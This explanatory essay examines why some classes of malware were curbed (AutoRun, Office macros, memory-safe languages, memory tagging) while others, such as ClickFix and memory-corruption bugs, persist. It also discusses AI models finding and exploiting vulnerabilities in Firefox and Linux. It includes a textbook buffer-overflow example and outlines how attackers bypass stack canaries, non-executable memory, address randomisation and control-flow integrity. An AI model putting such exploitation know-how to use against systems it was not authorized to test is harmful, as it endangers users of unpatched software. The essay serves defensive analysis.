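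In *Oops! It happened again!*, Zwienenberg and Willems (2019) explain why organisations leave patches uninstalled. Administrators often don't know which software their staff use, and a patch can break a program the company needs. They add that criminals study each patch to learn what it corrects, so publishing one can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Firewalls have made large outbreaks of network worms much rarer, but the computers behind them still have flaws that worms can exploit. Another worm can spread wherever computers accept connections and haven't been patched.

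### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. It might update a company's sales figures, but it can also download and run other software. In the late 1990s, the Melissa virus used a macro to email itself to the first 50 contacts in each victim's address book.

Microsoft responded by making Office ask the user before running macros, and by 2011 macros accounted for a negligible 0.3% in Faulhaber and colleagues' estimate. But users could still agree, and criminals learned to send documents disguised as invoices or protected files, with instructions to click the button that enabled macros. By 2019, Zwienenberg and Willems were writing that macro malware was back, about two decades after its first wave. A class of harm can seem solved for years because attackers have easier methods, then return when they lose those methods.

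In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. Windows labels downloaded files with the Mark of the Web. If Office finds this label on a document that contains macros, it no longer offers a button to enable them with one click, and the user has to take extra steps to run them.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that the use of macros in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives approximate numbers of campaigns:

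| Type of file | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with VBA macros, the main kind | just under 70 | just over 21 |
| Container files, such as ISO and RAR | about 70 | nearly 200 |
| Shortcut files | under 10 | just over 70 |

The 1,675% increase is from a tiny base. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce exactly that figure. But the increase in shortcut and container files was still larger than the fall in macros. The categories overlap, because a container can hold a shortcut or a macro document. Campaigns also vary in size, from perhaps ten emails to a million. The table doesn't measure how many people were infected, but it gives no sign that criminals were sending less malware.

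Container files let attackers get around the new defence. An ISO file is one such container, holding a copy of a whole disk. When someone downloaded one, it got the Mark of the Web but the document inside did not, so Office treated the document as local.

Attackers also began adapting before the block was fully in place. Microsoft announced the main part of it in February 2022, began the rollout in the spring, paused it in July after user complaints and then resumed it. A Proofpoint vice-president told Computer Weekly that criminals had started working on ways around the block when they heard the announcements.

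The decline in malicious macros lasted. IBM saw 93% less spam with VBA macro documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after March. Some of the replacements also faded. Disk images such as ISO files fell to about 4% of malicious containers and archives, because they have few legitimate uses in email and mail filters could therefore treat them as suspicious. Criminals tried OneNote attachments for about three months, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside documents from that note-taking program too.

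Many attackers then turned to ordinary links and to PDF files containing links. IBM notes that defenders can't block all such links or PDFs, because so much legitimate email contains them. Others went back to exploiting a flaw in old versions of Office that Microsoft had patched in November 2017. In 2023, malicious documents exploited that flaw more often than any other.

### Persuading people to run the command

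A newer method, ClickFix, needs no malicious attachment. The victim visits a web page that shows a fake CAPTCHA, browser update or error message, with instructions to fix the problem by copying some text and pasting it into the Windows Run box or a terminal (a window for typing commands). The text is a command that downloads malware, often an infostealer, which collects passwords and other valuable data. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* explains that this gets past email filters and browser protections against malicious downloads because the victim runs the command themselves.

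ClickFix accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team identified how an intruder first got in, according to *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (The Hacker News, 2026). By June 2026, the security company ReliaQuest had found it to be the leading way of delivering malware (Palmer, 2026, *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*). A month later, *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) described a Cisco Talos analysis that ranked phishing first. These rankings need not conflict, because a phishing email can lead to a ClickFix page. These findings all describe the customers of particular companies, so the 47% is not a share of all infections worldwide.

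Changing a default would be harder here. Office could stop running macros from the internet because most people never need them, but a terminal exists to run the commands its user enters. Companies can disable the Run box for staff who don't use it, and Windows or the browser can warn people who paste a suspicious command. But criminals can rewrite their instructions to explain the warning away, as they did with the macro button.

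Tricking the user was already the most common route of infection in 2011, accounting for 45% of infections by Faulhaber and colleagues' estimate. ClickFix is therefore partly a new version of an old method, and the closing of technical routes may explain only some of its growth.

### Why changing a default works, and why it takes so long

A changed default removes something that every piece of malware in the class needs. An AutoRun worm could be disguised from antivirus programs in thousands of ways, but every version needed Windows to start it from a USB stick. Once Windows stopped doing so, new disguises didn't help, and the change stopped even worms that Microsoft had never seen.

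Disabling a feature that malware exploits also takes it away from legitimate users. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*, explained why Microsoft, where he worked on security, had moved slowly on AutoRun. He wrote that "it's not a bug, it's a feature", because the company had designed it deliberately and other firms relied on it. Some sold USB sticks that opened their own software when plugged in. Microsoft gave these firms almost two years between announcing the change and sending it to everyone, and it offered a tool to reverse the update. Another Microsoft manager told The Register that the company had waited until the industry agreed.

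The danger had been widely known since 2005 at the latest, according to The Register's *Microsoft aims 'non-security' update at gaping security hole* (2009). In early 2009 even people who wanted to turn AutoRun off had trouble, because a fault in Windows stopped the relevant setting from working properly.

Microsoft also kept AutoRun for CDs and DVDs. Shostack acknowledged that someone could write malware for them, but Microsoft had seen none in use, and people burned CDs less often than they plugged in USB sticks. This sensible compromise left a loophole, because some USB sticks appear to Windows as CD drives. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) warned that Windows would treat them that way.

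The default for macros took more than 20 years to change, and complaints still interrupted the rollout. When a changed default breaks a company's spreadsheet, the company notices at once and knows whom to blame. Most people who benefit never learn that they avoided an infection, so a software maker that listens mainly to complaints will tend to act too late.

### Did total damage fall?

Nobody continuously measures the damage malware does, so we have to rely on partial evidence. Infections on Windows XP and Vista fell for at least several months after the AutoRun update. There is no equivalent figure for the macro block, because Proofpoint and IBM counted what criminals sent rather than how many computers they infected.

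The average infection has also changed. Many of the programs Microsoft detected most often in 2011 were adware, which shows unwanted advertisements. A ransomware attack can shut down a hospital's computer systems for days, so the damage could grow even if infections become rarer.

Ransom payments are easier to count because most victims pay in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public. Chainalysis, a company that traces these transactions, has estimated payments of about $567 million in 2022, $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Payments more than doubled in the year after Microsoft began blocking macros, so the block evidently did not stop gangs from finding victims. In 2024 police disrupted some of the largest gangs and more victims refused to pay, so that year's drop does not show that malware had become harder to deliver.

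Ransoms are a small part of the damage from ransomware. WannaCry's operators collected roughly $140,000, while the British government estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service in England £92 million in lost work and repairs.

Closing the older routes probably still prevented much harm. An AutoRun or network worm could spread between computers without further effort from its author, so a single release could infect millions. A ClickFix page has to persuade each victim to follow its instructions, which makes each infection slower and less certain.

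## Why did decades of patches and hardening not end memory-safety bugs?

Blaster, Sasser, Conficker and WannaCry all spread through memory-safety bugs, programming errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Software makers patch each bug when somebody finds it, and they harden programs by adding protections that make the remaining bugs difficult to exploit.

### How a long name can take over a program

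This function, written in the programming language C, greets a user by name:

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[8];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s", name);
}
```

The second line reserves eight bytes of memory, and the third uses `strcpy` to copy the user's input into them. `strcpy` copies the entire input without checking whether it fits. "Alice" fits, but a 40-letter name fills the eight bytes and then overwrites whatever is stored next to them, which is called a buffer overflow.

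The neighbouring memory usually includes the return address, which records where the program should continue when the function finishes. Forty random letters would overwrite it with a meaningless address, and the program would probably crash. But an attacker can choose input that makes the new address point to the attacker's own instructions, which then run with all the program's permissions.

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues describe the general form of these attacks in *SoK* (2013). Each starts with a faulty pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). The pointer may have moved past the end of its object, as in a buffer overflow, or it may refer to an object the program has already deleted. Using a pointer to a deleted object is a use-after-free bug, and the program may then treat data that an attacker has since placed in that memory as the old object.

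An attacker can do harm without running any new instructions, for example by changing a stored value that records whether he is an administrator, or by making the program reveal a password from its memory.

C and its successor C++ leave memory checks to the programmer, while memory-safe languages do them automatically. Most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, so their makers looked for protections they could add without rewriting billions of lines of code.

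### Four defences and the ways around them

A stack canary is a random number that the program places between a function's variables and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, and the program stops when it detects the change. However, some bugs let an attacker write directly to the return address without changing the canary. Canaries also do not protect the other places where a program stores code addresses.

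Non-executable memory prevents the computer from running data as instructions, so an attacker can no longer run his own code by sending it to a program as input. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. In return-oriented programming, they string together short fragments of that code. A large library of standard functions usually contains enough fragments to carry out any computation.

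An attacker who wants to reuse a fragment of code has to know its address, so address randomisation loads code and data at different locations each time. But a memory-safety bug can often be used to read memory as well as change it, and a single leaked address may reveal where the rest of the code is. Browsers make this easier because they run scripts from the websites people visit, and a malicious script can read the leaked address and assemble the rest of the attack as it runs. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and address randomisation, in programs including Firefox and Internet Explorer.

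When a program jumps to an address it has read from memory, control-flow integrity lets it continue only if that address is on a list of legitimate destinations. This blocks many attacks that chain together existing code, but the list has to be approximate because nobody can work out in advance exactly where a large program will go. An attacker may still be able to send the program to the wrong function on the list. Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop an attacker from changing stored data, such as the value that records who is an administrator.

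Szekeres and colleagues collected developers' measurements of how much each defence slows programs down. The test conditions varied, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | Widely used in 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | under 1% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, partial | 0% | 0% | Yes |
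| Address randomisation, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Checking every use of a pointer | 116% | 300% | No |

Software makers adopted the defences that barely slowed their programs. The only defence in the table that stops every kind of memory attack more than doubles the average running time. Compatibility also affected adoption, because control-flow integrity tended to break when a protected program used an unprotected library. Microsoft introduced a looser version of control-flow integrity for Windows in 2014 that slows programs less, and newer processors have part of the protection built in.

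These measures did make attacks harder. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a modern browser, because the part that displays web pages runs in a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) describes the industry's aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. This aim was to contain exploits, and Firefox's developers had privately accepted that reducing them to zero was unrealistic.

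### About 70% of serious flaws

In February 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company patched each year were memory-safety bugs. The share had hardly changed in 12 years. In May 2020 Google's Chrome team reported the same share for 912 serious bugs since 2015. About half of the memory-safety bugs were use-after-free bugs.

A steady share does not show that hardening failed, because the total might have fallen. At Microsoft the total had risen, but Miller also reported that attackers were exploiting a smaller proportion of the flaws soon after a patch came out, as one would expect if hardening made exploits harder to develop.

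Memory-safety bugs remained the main tool of the most capable attackers. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists), classed 39 of the 58 detected in 2021, or 67%, as memory corruption.

### Do the bugs run out?

If a program contains a fixed number of bugs, enough patching should remove nearly all of them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), looked for signs of a shrinking supply in public vulnerability records and could not rule out that people were finding bugs in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. He argued that if the supply is practically unlimited, an attacker is unlikely to find the same bug as a friendly researcher, so fixing it prevents little harm. Attackers can also use the announcement of the bug to break into any computer whose owner has not installed the patch.

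In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) reported a more encouraging result from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. They traced its vulnerabilities through 15 versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that the rate of vulnerability reports about the oldest code fell.

The decline was slow, though. Vulnerabilities in the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. If half of the remaining bugs disappeared every 2.6 years, about 7% would still be there after a decade. The true pace was probably slower, because the median leaves out bugs that nobody had yet reported.

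New code also brings new bugs. Ozment and Schechter found up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added or changed in each version. At that rate, a million new lines would bring 33 reported vulnerabilities, and more would be found later. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors did.

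Other projects showed no decline in vulnerability fixes. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for a related program, Tomcat. They expected fixes to become rarer as the easy bugs ran out, but found no sign that this had happened.

All of these studies count reported bugs, and the number reported depends on how hard people look. OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use, had few known vulnerabilities before 2014, mainly because few people were searching for them. After a notorious bug drew attention to OpenSSL, developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, so its record appeared to be getting worse while the software was getting safer.

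### Patches that leave part of the flaw

A patch can stop the attack that prompted it without fixing the underlying mistake. In 2018, for example, attackers exploited a use-after-free bug in an old scripting component of Internet Explorer. Microsoft patched it, but by early 2020 attackers had exploited three more bugs of nearly the same kind in the same component, each after a patch for an earlier one.

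Many zero-days are variants of flaws that were already public. Project Zero judged that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to such flaws, and in Google's review for 2022 the figure was 17 of 41 (41%). In a study of several thousand security fixes in open-source software, only 7% failed to close the hole completely. Variants probably make up a larger share of zero-days than that 7% because an attacker who understands one flaw knows where to look for the next.

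Software makers could prevent many of these attacks by looking for similar bugs whenever they fix one. That takes longer than blocking the known attack, and a team with users at risk has good reason to release the quick fix first.

### How quickly people install fixes

Heartbleed was the bug that changed OpenSSL, whose developers announced and patched it on 7 April 2014. A visitor could send a server a short message, falsely claim that it was long, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of the memory next to it, which might include passwords or the site's secret encryption key.

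*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that, among the million most popular websites, between 24% and 55% of those using encryption were vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug when it was announced. The most visited sites patched almost immediately, and 11% of sites using encryption were still vulnerable when the researchers began scanning two days later. Patching then slowed, and about 3% remained vulnerable nearly two months after the announcement. Attempted attacks had begun within a day of it.

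Even this was unusually fast, because the bug had its own name and logo and was on the evening news. But many operators only installed the patch. A site whose secret key might have leaked also needed a new key and certificate, yet only about 10% of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key.

The researchers also notified operators whose servers were still vulnerable. Patching was 47% higher among those they contacted first than among a comparison group, so part of the delay came from operators who did not know their servers were vulnerable.

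### AI finds bugs faster than people can fix them

Until recently, the number of experts who could find such bugs limited both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with strong hacking skills, so they could search their own software before attackers had similar tools. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

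Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has given the most detailed account of such a search. It had tried older language models, but they reported too many bugs that did not exist. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a newer system that gives the model a file, tells it the file contains a bug and asks it to write a test that triggers the bug. The system then runs the test and discards any suspected bug it cannot reproduce.

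*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using an earlier Claude model to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One of the bugs it found was 20 years old. Across all releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

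Memory-safety bugs are still a large part of the problem. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. About two-thirds of the entries with a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) are out-of-bounds reads or writes or use-after-free bugs.

Firefox has a paid staff, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic's count for open-source projects stood as follows:

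| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 of the total had gone out without outside review. But some maintainers also could not write patches quickly enough, and had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down for that reason.

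The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which puts the number of fixes at 217, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why this is lower than the figure of 629. Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the 629 includes every finding for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it is still small.

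Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had a different experience. He signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service and two weeks later received 372 reports in one email, with no false alarms that he could spot (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). He maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, but the project's own rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

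Large companies are also under strain. Security now takes up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June. Whoever runs the software then has to install these patches, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in discoveries could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

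### Can defenders drain the stock?

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Mozilla's technology chief for Firefox, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". The argument in Mozilla's April post depends on the cost of finding bugs. An attacker needs only one bug and can spend months of skilled work on it, whereas a defender has to find them all, which was always too expensive. If a model can cheaply find every kind of bug that a human expert can, the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla had not seen any category of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

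The results for curl offer some support for the idea that long scrutiny can leave a program with few vulnerabilities to find. Volunteers and professionals have examined its code for decades. When its lead developer spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, he was left with one low-severity vulnerability.

Firefox had not reached that point by the autumn. Version 159, released in late October, had 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Mozilla had by then run Anthropic's Mythos over the code for months, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 bugs that Mozilla didn't know about. Similarly, the radare2 maintainer had fixed everything an OpenAI programme found earlier in the year, and then received 372 reports from Anthropic. When a search stops finding bugs, it may therefore have reached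 only the limit of that model and its instructions, and another model may still find many more.

These counts are a poor measure of how many bugs remain. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, note that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory-safety bugs under one CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each. They also note that companies don't have to list such bugs at all. A better test would be to run the same model, with the same effort, on successive versions of a program and see whether it finds fewer bugs each time.

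### Why attackers may gain first

In open-source projects, attackers can often read the corrected code before users receive the update, and AI has made it much cheaper to turn that code into an attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which built attacks on six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a web page. The computing cost was $1,000.

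OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Each exploit gave an ordinary user higher privileges on the machine. People once assumed that most known bugs would never be worth an attacker's time, and many administrators still use that assumption to decide which patches can wait.

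Keeping quiet about a flaw until the patch is ready offers less protection than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an undisclosed vulnerability from small public clues, so open-source projects need to release fixes faster. Firefox moved to a shorter release cycle in September.

Patches now give attackers more help than in 2005, which strengthens Rescorla's case against announcing bugs. But attackers and defenders with similar models are also more likely to find the same bugs, which makes leaving a bug unfixed more dangerous. VulnCheck reports that duplicates among Anthropic's findings rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and suggests that others find and fix bugs while the reports are pending. Some duplicates may be repeat finds by Anthropic's own scans, but if a fair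 share came from other people, Rescorla's assumption that two searchers rarely find the same bug no longer holds.

So far there is little sign of a wave of attacks using the bugs from Glasswing. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure excludes any undetected attacks and any bugs that criminals found with their own models and never reported.

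Both predictions may come true, for different software. A browser maker with a large staff and automatic updates can find bugs, fix them and deliver the fixes within days or weeks, so defenders will probably gain there before long. Attackers will keep their advantage longer against a hospital scanner or a cheap home router, where the same bug may stay unpatched for years.

Programmers keep adding code, even to a browser. Mozilla plans to have its AI system check each change as it enters the program, which would catch many new bugs before release. Mozilla would have to keep running this check for as long as people write new code in C++, and improve it whenever attackers got a better model. One of Mozilla's older changes needed no such upkeep. Several researchers had escaped the Firefox sandbox by tampering with shared templates that the browser's privileged code relied on, so the developers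 locked the templates by default instead of correcting each case. Years later, they saw in the logs of the AI search that the model had tried that route many times and failed.

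## Which coding flaws have been closed, and what change closed them?

Mozilla has to keep checking new code for memory-safety bugs because C++ lets programmers write them. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Go, Swift and Rust, either prevent these bugs or stop the program before they corrupt its memory. Around 2019, Google began moving new Android development to such languages. The results are the strongest evidence that a class of harm can be closed in a product already in use.

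### How a language rules out a bug

The C program that greeted a user by name could copy 40 letters into eight bytes because C doesn't check whether they fit. Rust keeps track of each list's length, and a program that tries to reach the ninth item of an eight-item list stops with an error. An attacker might crash the program this way but can't overwrite adjacent memory. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains that these checks often barely slow a program, because the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the computer can run) can leave out those it proves unnecessary.

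Use-after-free bugs need a different solution. Java and Go have a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees an object's memory only when nothing refers to that object any more. This takes some time and memory. Rust avoids the cost by checking before the program ever runs. Each object has one owner, other code can borrow it, and the compiler rejects a program if a borrower might still use the object after its deletion. For example:

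```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
let borrowed = &name;
drop(name);
println!("Hello, {}", borrowed);
```

The second line borrows the name, the third deletes it and the fourth uses it. A C++ compiler would usually accept the equivalent program, which might then print whatever had replaced the name in memory. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version, so the bug can't reach a user.

In a large program, even careful programmers make the mistake of accessing freed memory. Christoph Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) gives the example of a programmer who notices that a program never frees the memory used by some objects and adds a line to delete them. Code in a distant part of the program, which this programmer may never have read, still uses those objects. A rule like "do not access freed memory" is correct but hard to follow when dozens of people maintain the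 code.

Controlling hardware or calling a function written in C requires operations that the compiler can't check, and Rust allows these only inside blocks marked `unsafe`. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, so reviewers can concentrate on them.

### What happened to Android

Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

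The number of memory-safety bugs fell too, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, a drop of 84%, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Together with the percentages, these counts imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, which offsets nearly a quarter of the fall. This rise might be displacement, but Android also grew over those years, and people may have searched it harder. Google says memory-safety bugs tend to be more severe than other kinds, so the total danger probably fell by more than the total count.

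Android still contains a lot of C++. Its November 2026 security bulletin listed 216 vulnerabilities, including a critical buffer overflow in a C++ file that could let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). The October bulletin listed only 25 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), so one month's count is weak evidence of a trend. But memory-safety bugs are clearly not closed in Android as a whole, and the argument that they have been closed is based on its new code.

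### One near-miss in five million lines

By late 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, so Vander Stoep reports a more than thousandfold reduction.

The one bug was a buffer overflow in an `unsafe` block of a library that reads image files. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it puts guard pages around large blocks of memory and a program that tries to access a guard page crashes.

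A rate based on a single bug is imprecise. The expected number of bugs could plausibly be as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs. If the average line is 18 months old and bugs take four years on average to find, only about 31% of them would have been found so far, and the true density would be about three times the observed one. Applying this correction to the pessimistic estimate of 1.1 gives 3.6 bugs per million lines, which is still 280 times lower than in C and C++, so the code's age and luck can't explain most of the gap.

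The choice of baseline matters more. Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, which is written mostly in C, found at most 33 reported vulnerabilities per million new lines. Fewer people were searching for bugs in 2006, which would lower that count, but OpenBSD's programmers were also unusually careful, and Android's older code may be a weak baseline. The observed density in Rust is 165 times lower than 33 per million, and the pessimistic estimate is about nine times lower.

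The `unsafe` blocks contain about 200,000 lines. If they were as error-prone as Android's C and C++, they would have around 200 bugs, but Google had found one.

Another Rust vulnerability was reported in December 2025, when the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, received its first CVE for Rust code. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes a timing error in `unsafe` code in Binder, an Android component, that could corrupt memory and crash the system. If Google's count should include this flaw, the density doubles to 0.4, which hardly changes the comparison. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, pointed out in LWN's *Quotes of the week* that the kernel's C code received 159 CVEs the same day, but nearly all of the kernel is in C, so the contrast is less impressive than it sounds.

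Rust may also have saved Google time. Programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Teams may have picked Rust for easier projects, although many of the same people wrote code in both languages. If the saving is real, it removes an obstacle that delayed the AutoRun and macro fixes, where the safer setting removed a feature that customers wanted.

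### Why the old code can stay

Rewriting all of Android's C and C++ would be very expensive, and Google argues that it is unnecessary because the bugs in old code gradually dwindle if programmers mostly leave it alone.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated when programmers had introduced and fixed 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a similar fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities was fixed each year.

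Google calculates that new code should have 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. The lower figure uses the vulnerability lifetimes from the study, and the higher one uses those Google observed in Android and Chromium. Preventing bugs in new code is therefore a better use of time than rewriting old code.

As in the OpenBSD study, the average leaves out undiscovered bugs, so the true average is longer. Even with an average lifetime of four years, about 7 bugs in every 1,000 would survive for 20 years, so the 20-year-old Firefox bug that Mythos Preview found is not surprising. But if AI searches keep finding old bugs in large numbers, bugs are removed more slowly than these figures suggest.

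A simple model shows why preventing new bugs works so well. Let N be the number of undiscovered bugs in a program, r the number that programmers add each year, and k the rate at which people find and remove them:

dN/dt = r − kN

The number of bugs stops changing when removals equal additions, which happens at N = r/k. If the bugs have a half-life of two years, k is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 a year. With 100 new bugs a year, the number settles near 288.

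The program's makers could try to double the removal rate, or they could write new code in a safer language and cut new bugs to 10 a year. From a starting stock of 288, the two policies lead to very different places:

| Years later | Bugs left with double the removal rate | Bugs left with 10 new bugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 288 |
| 2 | 180 | 159 |
| 4 | 153 | 94 |
| 6 | 147 | 61 |
| 10 | 144 | 37 |
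| Eventually | 144 | 29 |

The figures in the last column come from the gap between the starting and eventual numbers of bugs. That gap starts at about 260 and halves every two years, so after six years the number of bugs is still about 32 above the eventual 29.

For the first few months, searching harder works slightly better than the safer language. But it can only halve the stock of bugs, and the team has to keep up the extra searching to hold it there. The team also has to fix 100 bugs a year indefinitely, because programmers add that many. With the safer language, the number of fixes eventually falls to 10 a year.

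This bears on Mozilla's hope that AI can find all the bugs in Firefox. A search that raised the removal rate tenfold would also bring the stock down to 29, in about a year. But programmers would still be adding 100 bugs a year, so the search would contain the flaws very well without closing them. It would also be a break with the past, because Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of fuzzers, which test a program with huge numbers of random inputs, had not significantly shortened the lives of memory-related vulnerabilities.

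The model also suggests that Android's improvement had causes besides the change of language. In the model, even if new bugs had fallen by 90% overnight, the stock of bugs would have dropped by only 74% in five years. Android's reported memory-safety bugs fell by 84%, although the change was gradual and Google's programmers were still adding about as much C++ as Rust in 2024. Google says its efforts to make the remaining C and C++ safer may have contributed.

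### Tagging memory in code that stays unsafe

Old code stays dangerous for a long time, even if its bugs have a half-life of two years. Memory tagging makes many of those bugs much harder to exploit, including ones nobody has found.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how this works. The allocator marks each block of memory with a small secret number, called a tag, and gives the pointer to that block the same tag. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and crashes the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a buffer overflow fails as soon as it crosses into the next block. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so using an old pointer to a deleted object crashes the program too.

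The chip designer Arm published the original specification in 2019. Apple considered it too weak a defence, partly because the processor did not check access to some kinds of memory, such as global variables. The specification also allowed a faster mode that reported errors late, which gave attackers a moment to act. On Google's Pixel phones, researchers worked out the secret tags from side effects of the processor predicting its next instructions.

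Apple helped Arm revise the specification and designed its own chips and operating system around it. The resulting protection has been on by default in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air since September 2025, and it covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Earlier iPhones lack the hardware for tagging but have some of the software protections.

Apple's own team of attackers tried to rebuild real spyware attacks to work against the new system, but could not restore any of them, even by substituting new bugs. A few bugs remain usable, such as an overflow that stays within one block of memory. If a program stores a user's name and administrator status in the same block, the two share a tag, so a long name could still overwrite the status.

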